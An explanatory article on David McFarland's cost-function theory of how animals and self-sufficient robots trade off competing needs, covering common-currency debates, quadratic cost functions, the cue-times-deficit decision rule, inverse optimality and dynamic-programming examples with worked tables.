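# McFarland's self-sufficient robots and the cost-function theory of motivational trade-offs

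## Competing needs and the idea of a common currency

A motivational trade-off is a choice in which an animal or a machine satisfies one need less in order to satisfy another more. A hungry and thirsty mouse that finds food and water together has to make such choices because it cannot eat and drink at the same time. A working robot with a falling battery faces a similar problem, since charging takes time away from its work. From the 1970s, the Oxford ethologist David McFarland and several colleagues built a mathematical theory of these choices. They treated an animal's needs as a position in a space of internal states and asked which behaviour would keep the cost of that position low. They later applied the same reasoning to robots that must do useful work and refuel.

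Long before the mathematical theory, Aristotle wondered whether a person equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck between food and drink. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) studied a similar conflict in mice in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*. They kept 15 mice short of food and water and held each animal's head still in front of two spouts, one for water and one for salted liquid food. One odour meant that both rewards were available, and another meant that neither was. The mouse received the reward from the spout it licked towards first. Each session lasted hundreds of trials and ended when the mouse had had enough of both food and water.

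The mice took the same reward in long runs and then suddenly switched to the other. They did not get stuck, fill up on one reward before turning to the other, or always serve the greater need, which would have made them alternate regularly once the two needs were equal. A mouse was more likely to choose water the thirstier it was relative to its hunger, but its last choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. When the two needs were roughly equal, it repeated its last choice more than nine times in ten. Richman and colleagues measured thirst at any moment by how much water the mouse went on to take before it stopped, so their scale of need itself comes from behaviour. Any balancing the mice did happened over a session rather than from one lick to the next.

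### Motivation and action selection

Ethologists use "motivation" for the changeable internal conditions that make an animal respond differently to the same thing at different times. A full mouse ignores the food it ran to an hour earlier because its internal state has changed, even though the food is the same and the mouse has learned nothing new about it. Used this way, the word does not imply that the animal feels anything.

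Much of that internal state consists of deficits. A deficit is the distance between an internal variable, such as body water or stored energy, and its best value. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, write the food deficit as a function of |*h*\* − *h*|, where *h*\* is the set point and *h* the present value. They distinguish need from motivation. Need, in their model, is the present deficit adjusted for any change the animal can already predict. Motivation is need added up over time, minus a leak, from the moment the animal has access to food. Eating begins when this total crosses a threshold.

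Recordings from fasted mice fitted the distinction. When a mouse set off to look for food, activity fell in one group of neurons in the hypothalamus and rose in another, before the mouse had eaten anything. The hypothalamus is a region at the base of the brain that helps to regulate hunger and thirst. The samples were small, with four mice for each type of neuron in that test, but the result suggests that a quantity that tracks what the body lacks can move in the opposite direction to one that drives the animal to act, so researchers cannot measure one in place of the other.

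An observer cannot predict what an animal will do from its hunger alone, because it will usually have other needs as well. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, gives the example of a zebra that is short of food and water and within sight of a lurking predator. It could graze, walk to the water hole or stand still to avoid notice. Action selection is the process of choosing the most appropriate available action at each moment, given internal stimuli (blood sugar, body temperature) and external ones (grass, water, lions). Tyrrell distinguishes the problem from the mechanism. The problem is which action would maximise the zebra's expected genetic fitness, roughly the success of its genes through its own offspring and those of close relatives. A mechanism is a particular way of computing an answer, and very different mechanisms might arrive at the same one.

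Different movements make conflicting demands on the same muscles, which limits an animal to one action at a time. The physiologist Charles Sherrington pointed out this conflict in 1906, and he called the last neural stage at which the nervous system can resolve it the "final common path". McFarland and Richard Sibly adapted the idea in 1975 as the "behavioural final common path". The philosopher David Spurrett explains in *Time and the Decider* that their version covers competition in perception as well as in movement, and concerns the behaving animal as a whole.

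Whether two activities conflict depends on the animal's body and where it is. An animal can walk and chew at the same time, but if it has only one mouth, it cannot eat food on its left while drinking water on its right, an example from Spurrett's *Affording Affordances* (2018). Giving an animal a separate part for every activity would not remove the conflict. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett imagines such an animal, a living Swiss Army knife with different parts for drinking, eating and scratching its head, and observes that it soon runs out of places to put the appendages. Even with enough room for them, it would still have a single stock of energy and limited time to spend it in. Action selection is in that respect an economic problem, the allocation of scarce means that have alternative uses.

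### Why needs seem to require a common scale

An animal's water deficit is measured in millilitres, its energy deficit in kilojoules and a drop in its body temperature in degrees. Because these units differ, the animal cannot tell from the amounts alone whether being two millilitres short of water is worse than being five kilojoules short of energy.

An animal with a fixed order of priorities, such as escape first, then drinking, then eating, would never have to compare amounts, but it would leave a rich meal for the slightest thirst. Real animals, and not only mammals, seem to be more flexible. In experiments that set grooming, feeding and courtship against one another two at a time, male fruit flies alternated between the activities. *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility* concludes that flies have a hierarchy of needs but adapt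 it to circumstances. Alternation by itself is weak evidence that the flies weigh their needs, because it could also arise if each drive faded at its own rate, a possibility the study leaves open.

In a full trade-off, as opposed to mere alternation, the amount of one good that an animal will give up for another depends on how much it lacks of both. A mouse might give up a gram of food for a millilitre of water after a dry day, but none after a long drink. Such an animal has something like an exchange rate between food and water, which changes with its condition.

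Some theorists argue for a single scale of value because it is hard to see how an animal could manage many such exchange rates without one. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, calls this the "How else?" argument. Ten goods make 45 pairs, and without a common scale each pair would need its own schedule of exchange for every combination of deficits. If one food became less nourishing, the animal would have to revise every schedule that included it, whereas with a single scale it would only have to change one value. Sripada holds that the scale must be continuous and must represent how much better one option is than another, not just how they rank.

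The argument shows that a common scale would be efficient, but not that animals have one. Sripada treats that as an empirical claim that could be false for some kinds of choice. An animal may instead follow rules that tie a certain act to a certain situation, repeat what it has most often done before, or know which option is better without knowing by how much. Critics of the common-currency view add that people often choose by quick rules of thumb, because working out the value of every option would take too much computation.

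### Three meanings of "common currency"

Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, shows that two much-quoted statements make different claims, although they appear to make the same point. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover, who studied rats choosing between sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain, wrote in 1996 that orderly choice is possible only if the animal represents the utility of all competing resources on one dimension, which is a claim about something inside the rat. John McNamara and Alasdair Houston wrote in 1986 that anyone who explains behaviour by its evolutionary advantage has to find a common currency for costs and benefits. Their claim is about what a biologist needs to make sense of an animal, whatever is inside it.

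An *ultimate currency* is a single scale that describes the pattern in an agent's choices, whether or not anything in the agent represents it. For example, the giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* eats nearly any animal matter it meets, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but it does not eat its own eggs while laying them. A biologist can rank the slug's options by how many surviving offspring each would leave, and sparing its own eggs fits that ranking. During laying, the slug releases a hormone that inhibits movement of its mouth. This stops it from eating anything, including other food within reach, without any part of the slug comparing the value of a meal with the value of the eggs.

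Fitness is only one possible ultimate currency. Economists and behavioural psychologists construct scales from what an individual chooses, and these can rank options differently from a fitness scale. Laboratory animals, for example, will work for sweeteners that contain no nourishment. McFarland's theory includes both kinds of scale. It distinguishes the real harm that a state or activity does to the animal's prospects, which the cost function measures, from the weighting of needs built into the individual.

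A *proximal currency* is a scale of value represented inside the agent and used to select its actions. A conventional chess program, for example, generates possible continuations of the game, assigns a number to each resulting position and picks its move by comparing the numbers. An engineer can find those numbers in the running program, and changing them would change the move. Sripada makes a closely related distinction between a formal currency, which is a mathematical summary of an agent's preferences, and a mechanistic one, which helps cause the choice.

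A *felt currency* is a proximal currency that consists of experience. The physiologist Michel Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure the common currency*, proposed that animals and people settle conflicts between their needs by maximising pleasure. On this view, a person who is cold and hungry compares the pleasure of warmth with the pleasure of food and acts accordingly. Most work on value in the brain does not assume that the currency is felt. Sripada, for example, defines value by its effect on decisions and does not explore its links with pleasure and pain.

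Evidence for one of these currencies is not by itself evidence for the next. The sea slug's behaviour fits a scale of fitness that nothing in the slug represents, and the chess program has a scale of value but gives no one reason to think it enjoys a strong position. Cabanac's proposal shows how easily the currencies can be confused, because he measures pleasure in people by their ratings but in animals by their choices, which are what an ultimate currency describes. Inferring a felt currency from those choices takes a further argument, and philosophers and scientists dispute even the smaller step from orderly choice to a proximal currency.

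### What "optimal" means

An optimal choice is the best one available by a stated criterion, even if it is imperfect or poor by other standards. A cleaning robot that never stops to recharge may be optimal over the next hour because it cleans the most floor, but it will then stand idle with a flat battery for the rest of the day. Biologists must also choose what to measure and over what period. Many of their successes have come from narrow criteria such as the net rate of energy intake, which approximates fitness well enough while an animal is feeding but is little help in determining when it should stop and look for a mate. The number of eggs a bird lays looks too low when judged by young per nest but makes more sense over a lifetime, because the parent also has later broods to raise and well-fed chicks generally do better.

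McFarland (1977), in *Decision making in animals*, described how such a criterion can be used in research. The biologist calculates the strategy that would do most for an animal's survival and reproduction, then compares it with what the animal does. If the two differ, the animal may be choosing badly, or the biologist may have chosen the wrong criterion or overlooked a constraint, and the mismatch alone is not enough to determine which.

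### McFarland and his co-authors

McFarland became Reader in Animal Behaviour at Oxford's Department of Zoology in 1974. He retired from Oxford in 2000 and then, according to Oxford University Press, took up a two-year post as Professor of Biological Robotics at the University of the West of England, an unusual last appointment for a zoologist. Four co-authors matter most to the theory:

- Richard Sibly worked with him from the early 1970s. Their 1975 paper on the behavioural final common path set out an animal's preferences, and the internal and external causes behind them, as geometrical spaces.
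- Alasdair Houston published with McFarland from 1976 on the quantitative study of motivation, and later worked with McNamara on fitness as the currency of behaviour.
- Tom Bösser helped to carry the theory over to machines. McFarland and Bösser (1993), in *Intelligent behavior in animals and robots*, analyse animals, humans and autonomous robots alike as control systems with several tasks to perform.
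- Emmet Spier worked with McFarland on robots that have to keep themselves supplied with energy. McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, took up the loop of working, finding fuel and refuelling that such a robot has to repeat.

The move to robots sharpens an old question about animals, which is whether an agent that trades off its needs optimally has to feel anything. The same mathematics may describe a thirsty rat leaving its food to drink and a robot leaving its work to recharge. It is natural to suppose that thirst feels bad to the rat and that this feeling makes it drink, but few people suppose that a feeling makes the robot recharge.

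## The motivational state space and the cost function, 1975–1981

McFarland and his colleagues set out the theory in three works. McFarland and Sibly's *The behavioural final common path* (1975) dealt with mutually exclusive activities that compete for control of the body. Their *On the fitness of behavior sequences* (1976) quantified how much an action benefits an animal in its present state and derived a rule for choosing what to do next. McFarland and Houston's *Quantitative Ethology* (1981) was a book on the geometry of internal states. The central result can be understood with no mathematics beyond the slope of a curve.

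### An animal as a point in a space

If an animal needed only energy, a line could represent its reserves, with one mark for the best level and another for the level at which it starves. The animal's present condition would be a point on the line, and the distance from that point to the best level would be its energy deficit. If the animal also needs water, a second axis is added at right angles to the first. Its condition is then a point on a plane, and it has two deficits. Body temperature adds a third axis, and every other internal variable that matters to the animal adds one more. Together, these axes form the animal's motivational state space. Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, lists blood oxygen, body fat and money among the variables that could serve as axes.

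The point representing an animal's state moves through this space even when the animal does nothing, because its body burns energy and loses water. Each activity adds its own movement. Drinking moves the point along the water axis towards the best value. Eating an apple moves it along two axes at once, because an apple contains both water and sugar. The path the point traces over time is its trajectory, and two animals can start and finish in the same condition after following very different trajectories.

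An animal dies if its energy runs out or if its temperature rises or falls too far. These limits together form the lethal boundary, which Wawerla pictures as a hull around the space. The limit for one variable can depend on the value of another. For example, an animal that cools itself by sweating needs water, so a water deficit it would survive at its normal temperature may kill it when it is already overheated. Wahde (2007), in *Utility and rational decision-making*, notes that an animal's motivations generally keep it away from the boundary, and attributes this to evolution rather than to reasoning by the animal.

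The animal's behaviour depends on its surroundings as well as on the position of the point. Two equally thirsty zebras will behave differently if one is beside a river and the other is on a dry plain. Wahde therefore draws a second diagram, with thirst on one axis and the availability of water on the other, and joins the points at which the tendency to drink is equally strong. Each line is a motivational isocline, similar to a contour on a map. A mild thirst beside a river and a severe thirst beside a muddy puddle might lie on the same line. The decision rule of 1976 implies a particular shape for these lines.

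### The final common path

At Sherrington's final common path, one reflex gains control of the muscles, not a mixture or sum of the competing reflexes. Whole activities do not mix well either. An animal that walked to a point midway between food and water would reach neither. Some mechanism must give one activity control of the body and hold back the other, and hunger, thirst, the sight of food and the smell of a predator must all be able to influence the choice.

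If hunger and thirst both bear on one decision, they apparently have to be comparable, and a single scale seems to follow. Spurrett cites the 1975 paper as an example of this kind of argument, in which a bottleneck in the control of behaviour makes it more likely that the animal has a unified representation of value, or proximal currency.

The bottleneck means that only one activity can be in control at a time, but it does not determine how that activity is selected. In the egg-laying sea slug, a hormone switches feeding off. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines on a similar plan, with layers of control in which one layer could override another. These systems also put a single activity in control, but they cannot easily let a large amount of one good make up for a small loss of another. The argument is therefore stronger for an animal that demonstrably makes such exchanges than for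 one that merely does one thing at a time.

Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, defends a looser version. He does not require the path to be a single place in the brain, and he allows that animals learn many of the movement patterns involved. He also cites recordings from neurons that help direct the eyes. Before an eye movement, the activity of these neurons differed between two possible targets according to the expected return from each. Eyes cannot look in two directions at once, so these value-related signals appear in the circuits where the conflict has to be resolved. The finding is good evidence that a brain can compare returns at a bottleneck. But it covers two movements of the same kind, and a choice between food and water also requires the brain to put two different deficits on one scale.

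The 1975 paper included an idealised "command space", meant to represent how an animal's changing needs affect its behaviour. Spurrett recommends the paper's discussion for showing how hard such a space is to construct. Needs change at different speeds, alter one another's urgency and are sometimes hard for the body to detect. The mathematics of the cost function avoids this difficulty because it concerns what would be best for the animal, which has an answer whether or not the animal has any internal scale.

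### Why cost should rise faster than the deficit

The cost function expresses harm to the animal's prospects as a number. Ethologists usually look for the behaviour that minimises cost, while economists look for the one that maximises utility, but cost and utility differ only in sign. Activities, as well as states, can have costs. Drinking at a water hole, for example, may expose a zebra to lions.

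An animal can keep its costs low without calculating them. Wahde gives the example of *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that attaches itself to a rock and sweeps food into its trumpet-shaped mouth. When a noxious substance reaches it, the cell may turn away, reverse the beating of its hairs, contract or let go of the rock. The psychologist John Staddon modelled this by assigning each response a number that rises while the substance is present and then falls. Feeding has a constant number, and the cell performs the activity with the highest number. With suitable constants, the model reproduces the varying order of the responses quite accurately, although *Stentor* has no nervous system. The model has two adjustable constants for each of the four responses, so a good fit is only weak evidence of what happens inside the cell.

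Sibly and McFarland argued that cost should rise faster than the deficit, so that the variable in the most critical condition counts most. A simple case shows why cost would rise this way in an uncertain environment. Suppose an animal loses two units of water a day, dies when its deficit reaches ten, and has an even chance each day of finding enough water to recover fully. Starting with no deficit, it dies only after five dry days in a row, a chance of 1 in 32. From a deficit of four, it dies after three dry days, a chance of 1 in 8. From a deficit of eight, it dies after one dry day, a chance of 1 in 2. The first four units of deficit add about 9 percentage points to the risk of death, and the next four add more than 37.

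Many curves accelerate like this. The one in the example is exponential, because the risk doubles with every two units of deficit. Sibly and McFarland used a quadratic curve, in which cost is the square of the deficit, and Wawerla says they chose it purely for mathematical reasons. Deficits of 1, 2, 3 and 4 then have costs of 1, 4, 9 and 16, so each further unit adds more cost than the one before. A quadratic should also work for small deficits because almost any smooth curve is approximately quadratic close to its lowest point. This argument doesn't hold for large deficits, where the animal is in most danger.

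For an animal with a food deficit *x* and a water deficit *y*, the quadratic cost is

*C* = *x*² + *y*².

By Pythagoras's theorem, this is the square of the distance between the animal's present state and its ideal one. States with equal cost lie on a circle around the ideal, and the animal's task is to reach ever smaller circles as quickly as it can.

The formula holds only if one unit of food deficit does as much harm as one unit of water deficit. Kilojoules and millilitres don't meet that condition, so in practice each squared term needs a weight, as in *C* = *ax*² + *by*². The correct weights depend on the environment. Water deficit should have a larger weight in a desert, where a thirsty animal may have to travel far to drink. The weights built into an individual, which McFarland later treated separately as its goal function, may differ from the correct ones.

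Adding the squares also assumes that the harm from one deficit does not depend on the size of the other. This assumption does not hold for the overheated animal that needs water to sweat. Its cost function would need an extra term containing both temperature and water, so the value of a drink would depend on the animal's temperature as well as its thirst.

### The decision rule

The best activity for the next moment is the one that lowers the cost fastest. How fast the cost falls depends on how steep the curve is at the animal's present deficit and on how quickly the activity reduces that deficit. The slope of *x*² is 2*x*, so the curve is twice as steep at a deficit of 6 as at a deficit of 3.

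The speed at which an activity reduces a deficit has two parts in the theory. Availability, *r*, is how much of the resource the surroundings offer. Accessibility, *k*, is a limit on how quickly the animal can consume it. Wawerla's illustration is a bowl of soup, which is more accessible to someone with a spoon than to someone with chopsticks. The activity reduces the deficit at the rate *r*·*k*. If *d* stands for the deficit concerned, the cost therefore falls at the rate

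2 · *d* · *r* · *k*.

The factor of 2 applies to every activity, so it does not affect the choice. The animal should do whichever activity has the largest product *d*·*r*·*k*. McFarland and Spier later combined *r* and *k* into a single "cue" for use in robots, giving the cue × deficit rule.

Because the animal multiplies its deficit by the availability, a deficit of 6 with an availability of 2 produces the same tendency as a deficit of 3 with an availability of 4, or 12 with 1, if accessibility stays the same. On Wahde's diagram of thirst against available water, these points lie on an isocline that is a hyperbola, a curve that bends towards the corner where both are zero. If the animal added the two instead, the isocline would be a straight line. Researchers can plot isoclines from animals' behaviour, so they can use the shape to test the multiplication rule.

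Multiplication also means that an unavailable resource scores zero, however badly the animal needs it. An animal dying of thirst with no water in sight would have no tendency to drink, which is sensible, but it would also have no tendency to look for water. The theory therefore has to include searching as an activity with its own expected return. The builders of the later robots had to deal with the same problem.

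When an activity changes more than one deficit, its score is the sum of its effects on all the axes, each multiplied by the deficit on that axis. Suppose the food deficit is 6 and the water deficit is 5, and eating a juicy fruit reduces the food deficit at rate 2 and the water deficit at rate 1. The fruit's score is 6 × 2 + 5 × 1, or 17. Dry food that reduced the food deficit at the same rate but increased the water deficit at rate 1 would score only 7, so a thirsty animal might not eat it even when very hungry.

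### A worked example

For example, an animal might have a food deficit of 6 and a water deficit of 5. In each unit of time, it can reduce its food deficit by 2 by eating or its water deficit by 3 by drinking, and neither activity affects the other deficit. Eating scores 6 × 2 = 12 and drinking scores 5 × 3 = 15. The animal drinks, although its food deficit is larger, because it can reduce its water deficit faster.

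The starting cost is 36 + 25 = 61. After one unit of drinking, the deficits are 6 and 2, and the cost is 36 + 4 = 40. One unit of eating instead would leave deficits of 4 and 5, and a cost of 16 + 25 = 41. Drinking is better by only 1, so a modest danger could reverse the choice. If lions near the water added 2 to the cost of drinking, the total would be 42 and the animal should eat first.

When there are no lions, and the animal reconsiders what to do after each unit of time or as soon as it has removed a deficit, it makes the following choices.

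| Food deficit | Water deficit | Cost | Score for eating | Score for drinking | Next activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 61 | 12 | 15 | Drink for 1 unit |
| 6 | 2 | 40 | 12 | 6 | Eat for 1 unit |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 8 | 6 | Eat for 1 unit |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | Drink for ⅔ unit |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Eat for 1 unit |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

The animal alternates between eating and drinking because each activity reduces the need for it. Drinking reduces the water deficit, which lowers the score for drinking until eating becomes the better choice.

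The balancing in the table comes from the curvature of the cost function, and replacing the squares with a linear cost, *C* = *x* + *y*, removes it. Each unit of water then lowers the cost by the same amount whether the animal is parched or nearly satisfied. Drinking always lowers the cost at a rate of 3 and eating at a rate of 2, so the animal drinks until its water deficit is gone, which takes 1⅔ units of time, and only then begins to eat. It would do the same with a food deficit of 60. Giving food and water different weights could reverse the order, but the animal would still eliminate one deficit completely before starting on the other.

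A cost curve that flattened as the deficit grew would be even stranger. If the cost were the square root of the deficit, the curve would steepen as the deficit shrank, so an animal that started drinking would become more inclined to drink with every mouthful.

The best choice also depends on how steeply the cost curve rises. If cost rose with the cube of the deficit, the animal at the top of the table would still drink first, but by a narrow margin. If cost rose with the fourth power, it would eat first, because the steeper curve gives more weight to the larger deficit and less to how quickly each resource comes in. An observer who assumed a quadratic cost could therefore mistake an optimal choice under a steeper curve for an error.

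The quadratic cost function has a more serious fault near the lethal boundary. Suppose that a water deficit of 10 is fatal, and that an animal has a water deficit of 9.8 and a food deficit of 8. It can eat at rate 3 but drink only at rate 1, and it loses 0.2 units of water per unit of time. Eating scores 24 and drinking 9.8, so the animal eats. One time unit later its water deficit reaches 10 and it dies of thirst, though a short drink would have saved it. The quadratic cost does not rise sharply near the fatal value, so a deficit of 10 counts as only slightly worse than one of 9.8. A more realistic function would climb very steeply before the boundary, but it would give a less convenient rule.

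### When the best next step belongs to the best sequence

Sibly and McFarland's title refers to sequences of behaviour, but the rule is based only on the next moment. A walker who always takes the steepest way down may end up in a hollow halfway down the mountain. The rule may have a similar weakness, depending on the conditions.

In the food-and-water example, the rule does lead to the best sequence, provided that the animal can switch as often as it likes without cost. Removing both deficits takes 3 units of time eating and 1⅔ drinking, a total of 4⅔, in any order. Each unit spent on either activity reduces the remaining total by one, so at any given moment all schedules have the same time remaining and differ only in how they divide it between eating and drinking. For any remaining total, the cost is lowest when the two scores are equal, which at these rates means that twice the food deficit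 equals three times the water deficit.

An animal that follows the rule from moment to moment goes straight to this balance and keeps to it. It drinks for a third of a unit, which brings its deficits to 6 and 4 and both scores to 12. It then alternates between eating and drinking in very short bouts, spending 9 parts of its time eating for every 4 drinking, until both deficits reach zero at the same time. Its cost at each moment is the lowest that any schedule could have reached by then, so no other sequence can have a lower total.

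Over the whole period, the ideal alternation has a total cost of about 94, compared with about 97 for the schedule in the table, which has longer bouts. If the animal drinks its fill before eating, the total is about 110. An animal can therefore give up most of the switching with little increase in total cost, but giving up the balancing altogether increases it much more.

The match holds despite a steady loss of food and water, as long as the loss is the same during both activities and slower than the animal can replace it. It fails when present choices affect future opportunities. If the food in the example disappeared after three units of time, an animal following the table would be left with a food deficit of 2 that it could not remove. Eating for all three units and drinking afterwards would cost more at first but be the better plan if the food remained unavailable for long.

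Finding the best sequence in such cases requires planning ahead. One standard method, dynamic programming, works backward from the last step to the present. Wawerla points out that this requires perfect knowledge of the agent and its world over the whole period, and a decision about when that period ends, and doubts that any animal relies on it on a large scale. By contrast, an animal can apply the *d*·*r*·*k* rule knowing only its present deficits and the rates at which it can reduce them.

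The match no longer holds when switching has a cost, even if nothing else changes. Food and water are often in different places, and an animal spends time and energy going between them. Rapid alternation is ideal when switching has no cost, but here it would make the animal spend most of its day walking and little of it eating.

The fourth line of the table illustrates the problem. The animal has been eating and has deficits of 2 and 2. Under the rule, it should now drink and then return to its food, which accumulates a cost of about 4.9 and involves two changes of activity. Finishing the meal before drinking accumulates about 6.2 but involves only one change. If each change adds 2 to the cost, the totals are 8.9 and 8.2, so the animal should keep eating even though drinking has the higher score.

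Subtracting the cost of one change from the score for drinking would not fully fix the rule, because an animal that leaves the food will also incur the cost of returning. How long it should persist depends on what it will have to do later, which cannot be worked out from its present deficits and rates. The cost of travel would explain some of the persistence that animals show, but probably not all of it, because the hungry and thirsty mice that Richman and colleagues studied kept to one reward in long runs even though both spouts were directly in front of them.

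## Fitting cost functions to animal behaviour

The mice that stayed at one spout may have been choosing badly or avoiding a cost that the theory left out. In their 1976 paper, Sibly and McFarland offered a way to look for such costs by working backwards from behaviour. A researcher watches an animal, assumes that its behaviour is optimal and works out which cost function would make it so. The researcher then uses that function to predict what the animal will do in different conditions. If the prediction is wrong, the researcher revises the function and tries again. McFarland and Houston called this approach "inverse optimality" in their 1981 book.

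### Inferring weights from a choice

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an animal can reduce its food deficit at rate 2 and its water deficit at rate 3, and can switch between eating and drinking at no cost. If both deficits had equal weight, an animal with a food deficit of 6 should drink until its water deficit fell to 4 and then begin to alternate. A researcher finds that a real animal keeps drinking until its water deficit is 2. Under the weighted cost *C* = *ax*² + *by*², eating and drinking are equally good at that point only if

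*a* × 6 × 2 = *b* × 2 × 3,

which makes *b* twice as large as *a*. The animal behaves as if water had twice the weight of food.

This answer assumes that cost is quadratic. A cubic cost fits the same observation if water has six times the weight of food. Starting the animal from other deficits would not distinguish the two functions, because under both it should begin to alternate when its water deficit is a third of its food deficit. But if the researcher halves the flow of water, an animal with a food deficit of 6 should begin to alternate at a water deficit of 4 if its cost is quadratic, and at about 2.8 if it is cubic. Testing both flows would therefore rule out at least one of the functions.

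Even a successful fit shows only how the individual animal weights its needs, which may not match the real danger it faces. A caged animal with a constant supply of water may still give thirst a large weight because its ancestors lived in dry country. Grafen (2002), in *A state-free optimization model for sequences of behaviour*, describes a conventional view that natural selection made animals efficient optimisers in their ancestors' environment, so what they maximise in an artificial environment may bear little resemblance to fitness. In McFarland's later terms, the method gives a goal function, and further evidence about the environment is needed to tell how close it is to the cost function.

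### Tests on birds and fish

Kacelnik, Houston and Krebs (1981), in *Optimal foraging and territorial defence in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, studied a conflict between feeding and watching for rivals. Four captive males, each with a territory, fed in a large indoor aviary from two devices that released food when the bird worked for it. The supply at each device ran down during a visit, so there was a best time to leave for the other device. At the start of some sessions, the experimenters briefly introduced a rival male. The feeding bird could see him only while travelling between the devices. If it switched more often than was best for feeding, it lost food but had more chances to look.

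Kacelnik and colleagues predicted that the birds would make this sacrifice, and three of the four did roughly as predicted, but four birds is a small sample. If each bird had been equally likely to switch more or less often, there would have been nearly a one-in-three chance of at least three switching more often. Repeated sessions with the same bird can make the evidence stronger than the number of birds suggests.

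The experiment also shows how inverse optimality can put two different activities on one scale. If a bird is behaving optimally, its last extra trip must be worth about as much as the food the bird gives up to make it. Kacelnik and colleagues discussed using this argument to calibrate feeding against vigilance. The exchange rate is derived from the bird's choices, so those same choices cannot test it. An experimenter could test it by making the food run down faster, presenting the rival again and checking whether the same rate predicts the new number of trips.

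Three-spined sticklebacks make a similar sacrifice when they hunt water fleas. After seeing a model of a predatory bird, they attack less dense parts of a swarm, where they feed more slowly but should be better able to notice an approaching predator. A mathematical model predicts this change using Pontryagin's principle, a method for finding the best course of action over time when present choices affect later ones. The result supports the idea that the fish trade food for safety. But almost any cost function that includes both hunger and danger would predict a shift towards less dense parts of the swarm, so the direction of the shift is little help in working out the function's shape.

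A narrower criterion, such as energy intake alone, is easier to prove wrong. Wynne (1986), in *Foraging in the Barbary Dove*, gave doves two independent sources of food. At each source, the first response after a certain interval produced food, and the average interval sometimes differed between the two. A dove that stayed at the better source would miss food at the other, so the problem was how to divide its responses between them. A biologist could calculate the division that would bring in the most energy and compare it with what doves do in such a set-up.

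If the two differed, the mismatch would count against energy intake as the criterion. A researcher using the 1976 method could then add a cost for changing sides, or a benefit from checking on the neglected source, and one of these might restore the fit. The cost of changing is at least plausible. Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, cite five experimental studies, the earliest from 1978, in which animals stayed longer at each source of food or drink and switched less often when the sources were further apart.

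### The circularity objection

If a researcher may revise the cost function whenever a prediction fails, it seems that no evidence can refute the theory. Any record of behaviour is optimal under a function that gives a cost of 0 to whatever the animal did at each moment and a cost of 1 to everything else. Under that function, the claim that the animal minimises its costs only restates what the animal did. Nobody would propose such a function, but a researcher who keeps adding costs to save a fit is moving towards it.

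Pierce and Ollason (1987) raised a related problem in a strong critique of optimal foraging theory, the biological study of how animals should search for food. They describe the theory's basic tenet as the claim that foraging strategies are optimal by criteria a researcher can evaluate without knowing the animals' fitness. A cost function inferred from behaviour is not similarly independent of that behaviour, because the researcher has to know the behaviour before evaluating the function.

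If an animal in a fixed state prefers food to water, water to warmth and warmth to food, it seems that no cost function can describe its choices, because no single scale can rank the three. Economists worry about such cycles because, as Spurrett explains, someone with cyclical preferences would pay for a series of trades that left them with nothing. In McFarland's theory, the value of each option depends on the animal's state, so choices can appear cyclical because the state changed between them. An animal that chose food in the morning and warmth in the evening may have eaten during the day. To show that a cycle is real, the experimenter has to return the animal to the same state before each choice, which requires an independent measure of its deficits.

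The best reply to the objection that fitting is circular is that a function fitted in one situation must predict behaviour in another without adjustment. In the food and water example, the researcher fits the weights at one flow of water and uses them to predict the switching point at half that flow. The function would explain nothing if it needed a new weight for each switching point, but if it correctly predicted 20 new switching points with only two adjustable weights, it would be hard to dismiss as circular.

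Researchers seem to have run this kind of test much less often than the theory requires. The experiments on great tits and sticklebacks tested the direction of a change, not a cost function carried over from one situation to another. Nearly 40 years after the 1976 paper, Marshall and colleagues still used the sum of the squared deficits, justifying it as a reasonable way to give large deficits more importance. They could also point to nutritional experiments on organisms ranging from single cells to insect colonies, which other researchers had interpreted as showing that the organisms minimise their distance from an ideal diet. One simple function that works for so many species is better evidence than a separate function for each. But these experiments concern the balance between nutrients, and an animal might use an unrelated rule to balance food against danger.

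Biologists who defend optimality models often reply that the models are not meant to prove that natural selection produces optimal animals. On this view, a failed prediction is a reason to look for a wrong criterion or a missed constraint, and revising the model is ordinary scientific practice. In *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, Orzack and Sober address the harder problem of how tests of particular models bear on adaptationism, the broader thesis about the power of natural selection. They find that the long controversy had left this unclear.

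The defence is reasonable, but it limits what inverse optimality can show. If researchers infer the costs by assuming that the animal behaves optimally, they cannot then use those costs as evidence that it does. To test both the costs and the assumption, they need some way to determine the costs without looking at the animal's choices.

### Calculating costs from reproductive success

Houston and McNamara developed an alternative that derives the costs from the animal's expected reproductive success. The biologist measures or estimates how each action affects the animal's reserves and risk of death, assigns each final state an expected number of young, and works backwards from those numbers by dynamic programming.

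A bird has to survive the last few days of winter with an energy reserve of one, two or three units. It starves if the reserve reaches zero. Each day it can feed under cover, where its reserve has an even chance of staying the same or falling by one unit. Or it can feed in the open, where it gains a unit, up to the maximum of three, but a hawk kills it one time in ten. If it lives until spring, it will raise four young on average, whatever its reserve.

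With one day left, a bird with one unit has an even chance of surviving under cover, which gives it an average of 2 young. In the open, it has a nine in ten chance of surviving and an average of 3.6 young, so it should go into the open. A bird with two units cannot starve in a single day and should stay under cover. The biologist uses these values to calculate the best choice with two days left. For example, a bird with two units that stays under cover is equally likely to have a future worth 4 young or 3.6, an average of 3.8. Repeating this step gives the following values.

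| Days left | Expected young with reserve of 3 | With reserve of 2 | With reserve of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 3.90 | 3.70 | 3.42 |

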